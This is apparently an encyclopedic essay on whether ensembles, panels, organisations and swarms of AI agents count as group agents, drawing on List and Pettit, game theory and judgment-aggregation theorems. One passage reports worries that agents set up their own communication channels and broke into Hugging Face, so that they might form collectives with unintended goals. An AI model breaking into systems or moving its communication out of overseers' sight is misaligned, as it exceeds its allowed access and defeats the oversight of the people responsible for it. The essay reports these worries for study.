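# Whether collections of AI systems behave as group agents

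## Agents, ensembles and groups of AI systems

Large language models are programs that have learned from text to write prose and computer code and to operate other software. Developers often use them in collections. A developer may run one model many times and count the answers, run models from several companies side by side, or start thousands of copies that send one another messages. People then tend to talk about the collection as if it had a single mind, saying that "the team decided" or "the swarm wanted" something. People talked about human institutions this way long before AI, as when economists write that a firm pursues profits or newspapers report what a central bank expects.

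Philosophers have long disputed whether a group can ever literally have goals and judgments. A *group agent* is a group that itself meets the conditions for being an agent. Any other group is a *mere aggregate*, a set of agents whose joint behaviour can't usefully be described by attributing goals and judgments to the set. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives the example of the pedestrians on a street at a given moment.

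### What an agent is

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave an influential definition of an agent in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, and Kang (2015), in *Can Groups Be Agents?*, restates it closely. An agent is a system with representational states (in everyday terms, beliefs), which depict how things are in its environment, and motivational states (goals), which specify how it requires things to be. It can also process the two together, so that it intervenes when the environment fails to match its goals.

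*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes List and Pettit's example of an agent, a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. Its receptors scan a table top and register whether each glass, cup or bottle is standing or lying on its side. Its one goal is for them to stand. When a bottle is down, the robot rolls over to it, grips it and levers it up, adjusting these movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. Pettit contrasts the robot with a sunflower, which reliably turns to follow the sun but copes only with changes in one angle. He thinks it implausible to call the sunflower an agent. How much variation a system must cope with to count as an agent is a matter of judgment, so there will be borderline cases.

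Pettit requires an agent to be reliable only in normal circumstances, so it may sometimes fail. Odd lighting can mislead the robot about a bottle's position, which is a fault in its representations, and it may knock a bottle at the table's edge to the floor, which is a fault in its action. Kang notes that List and Pettit also require an agent's beliefs and desires to be consistent with one another. A group whose members disagree has many more opportunities to contradict itself than a robot with a single goal.

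The definition does not mention consciousness or a single connected body, and List applies it to animals, robots and companies. The parts of an agent need not be agents themselves, and Pettit gives the example of an animal's cells.

### Four kinds of collection

The simplest collection is several runs of one model, with the final answer chosen by majority vote. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose nine runs answer an arithmetic problem without access to one another's output, and five give 42, three give 40 and one gives 36. A few lines of ordinary code then count the answers and return 42.

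A panel consists of different models, often from different companies, that answer the same question separately. If three models put the chance of rain tomorrow at 20, 30 and 90 per cent, the panel's answer is 30 under a rule that takes the median (the middle value) and about 47 under a rule that takes the mean, although the members' forecasts are the same. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns the members' judgments into one group judgment, and an *ensemble* is a collection that works by a fixed aggregation rule. On List and Pettit's account, even a majority vote can give a group a judgment, since the group judges whatever most of its members judge. That judgment is a representation, but the goal and any action on the answer usually come from the person who asked.

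In an organisation, the members have roles. One model, the manager, splits up the task it receives. It might assign one model to write a piece of software and another to test it, send back work that fails, and assemble the rest into the final product. All of the organisation's output passes through the manager. Unlike an ensemble of isolated runs, an organisation is a *multi-agent system*, because its members act in a shared environment and can affect one another. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, list scientific research, software engineering, healthcare and financial analysis among the fields where people have used multi-agent systems.

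A *swarm* is a large multi-agent system without a fixed chain of command. For example, several thousand agents might share a message board. Each one reads the board, works on a task that looks worth doing and posts its results for others to build on. The output is whatever the agents have built up by the time one of them finishes the job or a person stops the run, and no agent needs to have seen all of it. Developers do not always need to provide the board. In *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* (2026), Lacsina reports that researchers found that thousands of AI agents had turned an obscure German wiki into a message board.

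Some researchers use "swarm" more strictly. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test in which each agent perceives only its own surroundings and can communicate only in limited ways, which is closer to an insect's situation in a colony. A shared board removes much of that restriction, because one agent's discovery can reach all the others at once.

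### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found by agents, that a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

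OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff started groups of agents on several open problems at once. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, run code and send messages within their own group. Staff asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. A team of nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Because of this result, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also replaced the underlying model with a further trained version when one became available, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them among the groups.

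The group that succeeded had roughly 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents launched. Another OpenAI model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (September 2026), company representatives said that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. Credit for the proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the Euler equations with Levent Alpöge of the rival company Anthropic, has asked whether OpenAI's models had a head start from the pair's drafts. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

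During the Navier–Stokes work, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. That is roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens, which suggests that the agents worked mostly separately and reported occasionally. OpenAI mentions no chain of command inside the groups, so the case most closely resembles the swarm. But people outside the groups acted much like managers, setting the goal, moving agents between problems and deciding which ideas to pass on. Anyone who wants to call the 10,000 agents one agent has to explain how much the group directed itself.

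There is also the question of how much the collaboration itself contributed. Ten thousand agents use a great deal of computing, and more computing improves results even when nobody collaborates. Fan and colleagues propose to separate the two with a ratio that they call the collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Here Φ_M is the performance of the multi-agent system, and Φ_S is the best that a single agent can achieve with the same total budget. If a team solves 66 problems out of 100 and a single agent with the team's whole budget solves 60, Γ is 1.1. When Γ is 1 or below, the team does no better than a single agent with the same budget. Fan and colleagues also cite findings that performance can stall or fall once the number of agents passes a threshold, because the members have too much information to take in. OpenAI reported no run in which a single agent had the same 130 billion tokens, so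 Γ for the Navier–Stokes proof is unknown. Even a high Γ would not settle whether the team is an agent. Traders in a market may price grain better together than any of them could alone, but few people would say the market has a purpose.

### Choices that depend on the others' choices

When agents affect one another, the choice that best serves one agent's goals can depend on what the others do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. An agent's *best response* is the choice that serves its goals best, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which every choice is a best response to the rest, so no agent can do better by changing its own choice alone.

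Suppose two agents, A and B, work on similar tasks and share a message board. Each has a partial result that would help the other, and each is scored only on its own task. An agent that works without help scores 1 point. Reading the other's result adds 3 points. An agent loses 1 point for the time it spends writing up and posting its own result. The table gives the scores, with A's first in each cell.

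| | B posts | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A posts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B posts, A scores 3 by posting and 4 by withholding. If B withholds, A scores 0 by posting and 1 by withholding. Withholding is A's best response in both cases, and the same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where both agents withhold and each scores 1, although both could have scored 3 by posting. An observer who considered each agent's own goal would predict this outcome, but one who credited the pair with the goal of a high total score would wrongly expect both agents to post.

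If the scoring changes so that an agent loses 2 points for reading the other's result without posting its own, the two 4s in the table become 2s. If B posts, A now does best by posting too (3 against 2), so the top left cell is an equilibrium. The bottom right cell is still one as well, since an agent that posts while the other withholds still scores 0. The scores alone no longer determine what will happen, which may depend on what the agents did last time or on what each has come to expect of the other.

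Suppose both agents do post. Each is still only making its best response to the other, even though from outside the pair looks like a team with a common purpose. So smooth cooperation is weak evidence of a group agent. It helps to know what the pair would do if the scoring changed again.

### What depends on the answer

Whether a collection of AI systems is a group agent matters most immediately for predicting what it will do. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain into the water to save a drowning child. They act together and share an aim, but Pettit argues that nothing in how the group is organised settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. One can only work out what such helpful individuals would probably have come up with. A company, by contrast, has procedures for deciding how to pursue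 its purposes when circumstances change. If a swarm of AI agents resembles the company, a forecaster can use the swarm's goals to predict how it will behave in situations nobody has yet observed. If it resembles the people on the beach, she has to model the members and how they respond to one another, which is a great deal of work for 10,000 agents.

It also matters for testing. If a developer tests a model by itself and finds its behaviour acceptable, that provides much of the evidence needed to judge a vote or panel, because the group's output is a known function of the answers its members give alone. The developer still has to find out how often the members make the same mistakes. In an organisation or a swarm, members also react to each other's messages, which are absent when an agent is tested alone. Such a test could not show, for example, whether agent A in the table would withhold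 a result from agent B.

Kang reports a related point that List and Pettit make about human groups. Someone who watches only the members often can't tell what the group's attitudes are, because they may not know which procedure turns the members' views into the group's. Kang concludes that List and Pettit have not shown that groups can be agents, but the practical difficulty exists either way, and it is worst for swarms. Someone who builds a voting system knows its rule exactly, while a swarm may have no rule that anyone wrote down. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries about agents that set up their own communication channels, as he thinks they did when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He expects such channels to help agents form ad hoc collectives and to make it easier for them to develop goals that their developers never intended.

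Whether a collection of AI systems is a group agent also affects who can be held responsible for the harm it causes. If the collection is a mere aggregate, responsibility has to rest with its members or with the people who built and deployed them. A group agent is at least a candidate for bearing some of it, as a company does when a court fines the company and not only its directors. But agency alone is not enough, since the bottle robot is an agent and nobody would blame it for a broken bottle. List holds that a responsible party must be a *moral* agent, which is more demanding, and he tentatively argues that companies and AI systems could both meet this standard under certain conditions. He advises regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have engineered them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers the liability to someone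 else. Such an arrangement is much easier to picture for an organisation of models run by one company than for a swarm whose members belong to many owners and found one another on an abandoned wiki.

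## What makes a group an agent

Philosophers have three main accounts of when a group is an agent. List and Pettit's account requires the group itself to have beliefs and goals that guide what it does. Interpretive accounts require only that an observer can explain the group's behaviour by treating it as an agent. Shared-intention accounts require the members to intend to do something together. The three accounts mostly agree about a well-run company or a crowd of pedestrians, but they differ on collections of AI systems, most sharply when the systems never interact and their answers are combined by majority vote.

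### Beliefs and goals by function

On List and Pettit's functional account, a state counts as a belief or a goal because of what it does in the system, whatever the system is made of. List suggests that group agents are a kind of AI system that runs on people and procedures. The account therefore applies unchanged to groups whose members are themselves AI systems.

In a company, the sales forecasts the board has adopted can serve as beliefs, and the business plan as a goal. As Fourie (2026) recounts in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, the philosopher Peter French held that a corporation also has an internal decision structure, consisting of an organisational chart and rules for making decisions. This structure turns what many individuals want and do into one corporate decision. Suppose the chief engineer wants to delay a product, the sales director wants to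 launch it, and the rules leave the matter to the board, which votes to launch in March. The company now intends to launch in March, and the engineer works towards a date she argued against. List thinks such disagreements don't count against the company's agency, as long as social scientists still need to treat the company as an agent to explain its overall behaviour.

The members don't need to form a joint intention either. List and Pettit differ here from most writers on the subject, as Shussett notes in an encyclopedia entry that shares the title of their book, *Group Agency*. Members of a large group agent may not even know that the others exist, as in List and Pettit's example of a terrorist cell, which Shussett cites. The group's view also doesn't have to match the majority's on every question, and sometimes it shouldn't, because majority votes on connected questions can contradict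 one another.

Pettit lists five elements of group agency: flexible pursuit of a purpose, the acquiescence of the members, authorising a voice, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. A trade union illustrates all five. It looks for new ways to raise wages when the old ones fail, and its members go along with decisions they may have opposed. Its negotiators speak for it, and its conference and committees work out what they should say. When the negotiators sign a two-year agreement, the employer can hold the union to it in the second year, even if all the negotiators have left by then.

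### Markets, generations and rescuers

Newspapers report that the bond market is afraid of inflation, or that a generation has lost faith in banks. Pettit contrasts the bond market and a generation with group agents. The remark about the generation is best read as a summary, meaning that most people of a certain age distrust banks. People born in the same decade have no procedure for deciding anything as a group, and nobody can speak for them.

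Some philosophers have thought that all talk of group beliefs merely summarizes what the members believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a counterexample by Margaret Gilbert. A company sets up one committee on its dress code and another on its phone system, and by coincidence they have the same members. All the members think that spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that the others think so. It seems right to say that the dress code committee believes this and wrong to say that the phone committee does, although a head count gives the same result for both. The same applies to nine runs of a language model that vote on an arithmetic problem. All nine would probably name Paris as the capital of France, but the ensemble has reached no judgment about France because its voting rule has been applied only to the arithmetic problem.

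The bond market is a harder case than the generation, because prices respond to news quickly and often accurately, much as an agent's beliefs should. But the market has no goal. Traders sell a government's bonds because they expect to lose money on them. If the government then changes its budget, each trader reconsiders her own position, and no one has the job of working out what the market should do next. Even if a panel of forecasting models has a good median forecast, it lacks a goal too.

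The sunbathers who form a chain to save a swimmer have a common aim and adjust to one another. List says that workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good likewise act jointly, and that organised groups often depend on joint action, but that the agents in these cases are still the individuals. Suppose the sunbathers then found a lifesaving club, with a rota, a budget and a committee that can decide to buy a boat. The club can respond to dangers that nobody on the beach had thought of, even after all its founders have moved away. Shussett says that List and Pettit distinguish a group from a mere collection in much the same way, since a group can survive a change of membership that would turn a collection into a different one.

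### Explaining a group by treating it as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test of agency that applies to anything. An observer takes the *intentional stance* towards a system by supposing that it has beliefs and goals, predicting what it would do if it acted sensibly on them, and comparing the prediction with what it does. If this method predicts the system's behaviour "usefully and voluminously", the system is an agent. List points out that physics is a better way to predict the behaviour of the solar system or a volcano.

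Deborah Tollefsen applies this approach to organisations. According to a review of her book *Groups as Agents*, the observer assumes that the group has a rational point of view, from which it can assess whether its attitudes are consistent and true, and then attributes to it the attitudes that a rational agent ought to have. In one of her examples, an observer can predict that the car maker Ford will discount its large vehicles if petrol prices rise, because Ford wants to avoid losses and believes that fewer people will buy them. In her earlier *Interpreting Organizations*, Tollefsen adds that a rational point of view is also where deliberation happens and where authority and responsibility lie. This makes her account stricter than a test of prediction alone, which a flock of birds may pass even though it does not deliberate.

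List accepts the test, but he treats passing it as evidence that a system really has the beliefs, goals and capacity to act that his definition requires. For an interpretivist, being interpretable as an agent is all it takes to be one. List argues that some groups pass, starting from the claim that social scientists can't make sense of certain organised groups without treating them as agents. Economists apply models of rational choice to firms, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. He adds that if an explanation can't do without some property, people have a provisional reason to believe that the property is real, as they do with gravity. He concludes that they have a provisional reason to believe that these groups are agents. It is provisional because a better theory might not need group agents.

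List and the interpretivists could disagree about A and B, the two agents on a message board. While both keep posting under the changed scoring rule, an observer can predict them well by supposing that the pair wants a high total score. If only prediction mattered, the pair would be an agent for as long as the scoring stayed the same. List could say instead that the observer had good evidence for a group agent, but that there wasn't one. An interpretivist can reasonably answer that useful predictions must also hold when circumstances change, and a causal test can include that requirement. But then the observer has to know something about how the group works inside. *Explaining collective agency* defends an interpretive account along these lines and rejects the idea that an interpreter can treat a group as a black box.

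### Intending to do something together

John Searle, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, imagines people sitting on the grass who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. In a second version, they are actors, and running to the shelter is a scene in their play. They make the same movements in both versions, but only the actors intend to do something together. Searle thinks this intention has the form "we intend" and cannot be reduced to any set of intentions of the form "I intend".

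Michael Bratman thinks that ordinary individual intentions are enough if they connect in the right way. On a simplified version of his account, two people share an intention to wash the dishes if three conditions hold:

1. Each intends that the two of them wash the dishes.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that mesh.
3. All this is common knowledge between them, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

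Plans mesh if the people can carry them all out together. If one person insists on a certain detergent and the other insists on hot water, their plans mesh, but if they insist on different detergents, their plans don't mesh and they don't yet share an intention to wash the dishes. Bratman does not think that any of this creates an agent beyond the two people.

Gilbert goes further, holding that people who make a *joint commitment* form a "plural subject", which acts as one. If two people jointly commit to a walk and one wanders off, the other is entitled to complain. Raimo Tuomela locates the difference in how members think. In what he calls the we-mode, they reason from the group's standpoint and form their own intentions on that basis. Kirk Ludwig's notion of a *proxy agent* helps explain larger groups, in which a few authorised people act on behalf of everyone else.

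Chimpanzee hunting shows why such conditions might matter. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) describes the psychologist Michael Tomasello's interpretation of how chimpanzees hunt monkeys in the wild. The chimpanzees position themselves around the prey so well that they look like a team. Once one catches the monkey, though, each tries to grab all the meat, and the strongest usually gets most of it. Tomasello concludes that each was hunting for itself all along. Someone studying a group of AI agents could likewise look at what they do after finishing the joint task, or when one of them can take the whole reward.

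It is less clear whether AI systems can share intentions. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that the traditional theories require shared consciousness and human subjectivity, and so exclude AI members by definition. This criticism applies to Searle, who places all intentions in individual brains, but it applies less well to Bratman, since the three conditions above mention only intentions and knowledge. Anyone willing to say that a language model intends to finish a program can at least ask whether two models intend to finish it together.

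### Verdicts on the four collections

The table applies the accounts to the vote, the panel, the organisation and the swarm.

| | Functional | Interpretive | Shared intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vote** | No, unless it steers a continuing task | No more an agent than one model giving the same answers | No |
| **Panel** | No, since it has no goal | Too little behaviour to interpret | No |
| **Organisation** | Yes, if the goal belongs to more than the manager | Yes, if the goal predicts what it does next | Only if the members intend the joint project |
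| **Swarm** | Depends on whether it can redirect itself | Depends on whether goals predict it well | Perhaps, in small clusters |

The organisation comes closest to qualifying as an agent on every account. Even so, a sceptic could say that the manager is the only agent and that it uses the other models as tools. List and Pettit's account allows for central control, since a group can authorise a single member to decide, as in a dictatorship. One way to test the sceptic's claim is to replace the manager halfway through the project. The goal belonged to the organisation if the written plan, the division of roles and the tests keep the project heading towards it, and to the old manager if the new one has to start from nothing.

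As for shared intention, a model told to test a file may not know that it is contributing to a joint project. Developers could easily give every member the same description of the project, including a statement that everyone has received it, which would bring the members much closer to common knowledge. It is harder to establish whether they would then intend the project or only their own parts of it.

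The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem had a common task and a way to share results, but OpenAI's staff chose the task and moved ideas between groups. On the functional account, the staff and the agents together more plausibly count as a group agent than the agents alone. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* argues that such mixed agents are possible and gives three criteria: the parts must have aligned goals, contribute different abilities, and interact in a stable way. The staff and the agents plausibly met the first two, but the effort was over in 88 hours, so it gives little evidence about whether their interaction was stable.

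In the remaining case, the vote, nine runs might answer an arithmetic problem and a counter return the most common answer. That ensemble makes a judgment but does not act on it. Developers can also use a vote to choose actions. Suppose that nine runs are repairing a website. At each step, they all read the same log of what has happened so far, and each proposes the next command. The counter carries out the most popular proposal and adds the result to the log. If a repair fails, most of the runs read about the failure and propose something else. The system as a whole now represents the state of the website, has the goal of making it work, and acts to achieve that goal, so it seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions. An interpretivist who saw only the commands would predict them from that goal as easily as if a single model had sent them. Yet no run ever sees what another proposed, and on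 Bratman's account they no more share an intention than the people who ran out of the rain. A defender of shared intentions could accept that the system is an agent but deny that it is a *group* acting together. On the functional account, what the vote is used for matters more than the lack of contact between the runs.

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argue that much of what developers call a multi-agent system is closer to an ensemble. Researchers have studied multi-agent systems since the 1980s, and they traditionally expect an intelligent agent to react to its surroundings, take the initiative and be social, which includes reasoning about other agents' goals and negotiating with them. La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models do the first two. But developers mostly train each model separately to answer users, then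 script its role in a prompt. A central program often passes one model's output to the next, so the surrounding software handles the cooperation. In many systems the models also run in a fixed sequence or in parallel, and seldom work at their own pace while handling messages that arrive at unpredictable times.

Some of the failures that La Malfa and colleagues cite support this. In a system called Camel, two models that were supposed to instruct and assist each other sometimes swapped roles or got stuck in an endless exchange of messages. A survey of failures in such systems attributed 37 per cent of them to poor coordination or misalignment between agents. La Malfa and colleagues wrote before the large swarms of 2026, whose agents choose what to send to one another, so their description fits scripted pipelines better than it fits those swarms. Their complaint is also about whether a system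 contains several social agents, not whether the system as a whole is one agent. The nine runs that repair the website would completely fail their standard for social agents and still meet List and Pettit's standard for a group agent.

### Copies of one model

The nine runs all use the same model, so it is unclear how many members the group has. They could count as nine agents that disagree, or as one agent that answered the same question nine times.

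On a functional account, it makes sense to count agents by their beliefs and goals rather than by their software. Two agents in a swarm may run on the same model even though one has found a useful lemma that the other has never seen, and one is trying to prove what the other is trying to refute. Treating them as a single agent would mean saying that it both knows the lemma and doesn't, so it is simpler to count two. The runs in the arithmetic vote have the same question and the same information, and differ only through chance in the choice of words. Describing them as one agent answering nine times seems at least as good as counting nine agents. The split of five, three and one then shows how unsure that agent is, as it would if a forgetful person were asked the same question nine times.

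Whether we count one agent or nine also affects how the other accounts apply. A single agent has nobody to share an intention with. If List and Pettit's demand for consistency applies to that agent, its three different answers are a fault in its beliefs, whereas nine members can disagree without any of them being irrational.

As Shussett explains, the philosopher Carol Rovane denies that nature fixes the boundaries of agents in advance. An agent exists where deliberation and choice proceed from a single point of view, and it takes effort to bring one about. When people form a group agent, part of their own thinking becomes the group's, so each of them is no longer fully unified. On this view, whether a thousand copies of one model are one agent or many depends on how they deliberate. They are closer to one if they pool what they know and decide together what to do, and they are many if each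 decides separately. This can change during a single task, for instance when agents that have been working separately start reading a shared board.

### Goals in an "as if" sense

Manuel Velasquez made what Fourie calls the strongest sustained objection to corporate agency. He argued that actions always originate in a corporation's members, while the corporation shapes their intentions and carries them out. He later distinguished *intrinsic* from *as-if* intentionality. In his view, a person literally has beliefs and purposes in a conscious mind, while a group has them only by analogy or because somebody has declared that it should be treated as if it had them, as is common in law.

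For human groups, the objection depends on a contrast between members who really have goals and a group that borrows them. That contrast is much harder to draw when the members are language models. If real goals require a conscious mind, and the models have none, then the models, like the swarm, have only "as if" goals. In that case, someone could consistently deny that either has real goals, but couldn't consistently count the models as agents and exclude the swarm because it isn't conscious.

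Pettit's reply, which he developed with List, compares a group's members to neurons. Psychologists can't in practice predict what a person will do from the activity of individual neurons, and this justifies describing the person in terms of beliefs and goals. A group agent is similarly hard to predict from its members, so the same kind of description is justified. List and Pettit admit that people attribute beliefs to a group's members and not to neurons, but they think the comparison still holds. Pettit's emphasis on voice and commitment strengthens the reply. An employer who relies on a union's signature is relying on a literal commitment by the union, because the union has procedures that make its later conduct fit what its negotiators said.

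Spiegel thinks the comparison with the brain shows at most that talk of group agents is convenient, which doesn't mean they exist. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas more simply than an account of every particle would, but they reduce entirely to statistical mechanics. Spiegel expects that AI-assisted research may one day describe the behaviour of groups through their individual members in the same way. Other critics add that we don't need group agents to explain anything further once we allow for members who act strategically.

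The gas is an awkward example for Spiegel, though, because a property can depend entirely on the parts and still be real, and hardly anyone concludes from statistical mechanics that gases have no temperature. Spiegel's stronger objection is that List and Pettit argue that it is simpler to treat a group as one agent, but give no example of a group that can be described better without mentioning its members. It should be easier to look for an example among AI collections, since developers can often record every message and run the same group again. Whether a swarm's goals are real or "as if" may not matter much to someone who only wants to predict it, provided that the predictions hold in new situations. It matters more to someone who wants to punish the swarm. Spiegel discusses the penalty of about five billion dollars that US authorities imposed on Facebook for privacy violations, and objects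 that an employee who knew nothing about them may lose her job as a result.

### Responsibility without consciousness

To defend holding some groups responsible, List cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap, and holding the company itself responsible could have closed it.

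List holds that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make judgments about right and wrong and respond to them, has access to the information it needs for those judgments, and has control over its choice. He does not argue that someone must be responsible merely because there would otherwise be a gap in responsibility. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which people bear little blame, and the hurricane isn't to blame either. He thinks that well-organised companies can meet the conditions, for instance through compliance departments and ethics committees, and that outsiders can challenge such a company with moral reasons and expect an answer.

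The group itself must have the capacity. On List's account, a swarm of 10,000 models that can each discuss ethics fluently is not a moral agent if no procedure lets an objection change what the swarm does. An organisation of models could come closer if one member reviewed planned actions and could stop them. In the vote that repairs the website, an objection could change what the group does only if most of the runs raised it at the same step.

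When a group is responsible for an action, its members and makers can be responsible too. List holds people responsible for what a group agent or an AI system does to the extent that they knowingly carried out the action, authorised it or designed the system. But he compares designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but normally aren't responsible for what those children do as adults. Where a system can't be a responsible agent and society still wants to use it, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if they weren't at fault.

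None of this implies that a group has experiences. Agency and moral agency, as List defines them, concern what a system can do, and an outside observer can study them. *Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience. List thinks a system must be conscious, or at least potentially conscious, to matter morally in its own right. Companies may still have legal rights, such as the right to own property, but only because those rights serve people and perhaps other creatures who matter in their own right.

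His reason for thinking that companies aren't conscious is empirical. Drawing on neuroscience, he supposes that consciousness occurs only in systems that integrate information intensely, with massive internal feedback like that in the mammalian cortex. In 2021 he saw nothing like this in companies or conventional computers, although he allowed that future AI systems built more like brains might have it. If he is right, a group whose members are conscious, such as a company, isn't necessarily conscious itself.

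## Voting and the consistency of a group's judgments

List and Pettit require an agent's beliefs to be consistent with one another so that they can guide what it does. The bottle robot's beliefs can't guide it if it believes both that a bottle is standing and that the bottle has fallen over. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit writes that a system that believes p, and then learns that p implies q, must either come to believe q or give up one of the other two beliefs. But a group that decides by majority vote can contradict itself even when all its members reason perfectly.

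### Three models and a broken web page

Suppose three models look after a shop's website and the checkout page stops working. They vote on three statements. The first, p, is that the latest update broke the page. The second is that if the update broke the page, undoing the update will fix the page. The third, q, is that undoing the update will fix the page.

| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
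| **Model A** | True | True | True |
| **Model B** | True | False | False |
| **Model C** | False | True | False |
| **Majority** | True | True | False |

Model A thinks the update caused the fault and expects that undoing it will work. Model B also thinks the update caused the fault, but thinks that it damaged the customer database as well, so undoing it won't be enough. Model C attributes the fault to the company that processes the payments. It agrees that undoing the update would cure a fault that the update had caused, but doesn't think this is such a fault, so it doesn't expect undoing the update to work. Each model's position is consistent, but the majority's is not. A majority judges that the update caused the fault, and a majority judges that undoing the update would cure a fault it had caused. Together these judgments imply that undoing the update will fix the page, but a majority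 also judges that it won't.

The contradiction arises because a different pair of models makes up the majority on each statement, and only Model A accepts both p and "if p then q". Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. It generalises the *doctrinal paradox*, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified in courts with several judges. Most of the judges may find that the contract was valid, and most may find that the defendant broke it, while most also find that the defendant isn't liable. For Pettit it is a dilemma because a group can guarantee that it follows its members on every question or that its judgments are consistent, but not both.

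There are four consistent ways to answer the three questions. If each model picked one of the four at random, 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 per cent, would produce the contradiction. Models with similar training will usually agree more often than random choice would predict, and models that agree completely can't produce the contradiction. But a group that works on a long task has to answer many connected questions, and each one is another chance for the majorities to conflict.

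### Estimates that break a shared constraint

The same thing can happen with numbers. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who forecast a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. All three accept that GDP is productivity multiplied by the number of workers, and each expert's forecasts are consistent with this.

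| | Productivity (euros per worker) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1** | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| **Expert 2** | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| **Expert 3** | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| **Median** | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| **Average** | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

The median productivity forecast multiplied by the median forecast for the number of workers is 2,756 billion euros, but the median GDP forecast is 2,900 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, since they imply a GDP of 3,090 billion while the average GDP forecast is about 3,016 billion. A panel of forecasting models would have the same problem if a program took the median of each quantity separately.

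Averaging does preserve constraints that only involve addition. If every model's total is the sum of its parts, the average total is the sum of the average parts. Taking medians can break even these constraints. Suppose three models forecast how many machines will break down at each of two sites and in total. One expects a single breakdown at the first site, another expects a single breakdown at the second, and the third expects none. The median forecast is zero for each site but one for the total.

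Dietrich and List nevertheless favour the *median rule*, which takes the middle estimate for each variable. With an odd number of members, it is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. A few absurd estimates can't move the median far, whereas one guess of a million pounds for the weight of an ox would greatly raise an average. The median also gives members less reason to misreport their estimates and can be very accurate under the right conditions. Its weakness is that it treats each variable separately.

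### Six conditions that no rule can meet

Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 limits how far a cleverer aggregation rule can avoid these contradictions. They list six conditions that a good rule might meet, and prove that no rule meets all six when the questions are connected in a certain way. For each condition, the table also gives a rule that violates it.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that violates it |
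|---|---|---|
| **Universality** | The rule accepts any combination of votes, as long as each member is consistent | The median, for use only when the members' estimates line up |
| **Collective rationality** | The group's judgments are always consistent | A separate majority vote on each question |
| **Anonymity** | It makes no difference which member holds which view | One member decides everything |
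| **Pairwise neutrality** | When members split between two complete sets of judgments, the rule favours neither set because of its content | The same fixed answers, whatever the votes |
| **Issuewise independence** | The group's judgment on a question depends only on the members' judgments on that question | Voting on premises and deriving the conclusion |
| **Reinforcement monotonicity** | If a member switches to the group's judgments, the group's judgments stay as they are | Averaging |

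Under pairwise neutrality, if Models A and B can get the group to adopt their complete set of answers over Model C's, they must also be able to get it to adopt C's set if they and C trade answers. Averaging can violate reinforcement monotonicity. If half of a group estimates 10 and the other half 20, the average is 15, but if a member who said 10 switches to the group's answer of 15, the average rises above 15.

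The theorem applies to problems that Dietrich and List call *non-simple*. A problem is non-simple if it allows a contradiction between judgments on three or more questions that disappears when any one of the judgments is dropped. "The update broke the page", "if it did, undoing it will help" and "undoing it won't help" form such a contradiction. So do a productivity of 106,000 euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros, since any two of these figures could be true together but all three could not.

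The contradiction can arise only among three or more judgments. If one majority accepts one statement and another majority accepts a second, at least one member belongs to both majorities. That member is consistent, so the two statements must be compatible. Three majorities may have no member in common, so the group can accept three statements that cannot all be true even though each member is consistent.

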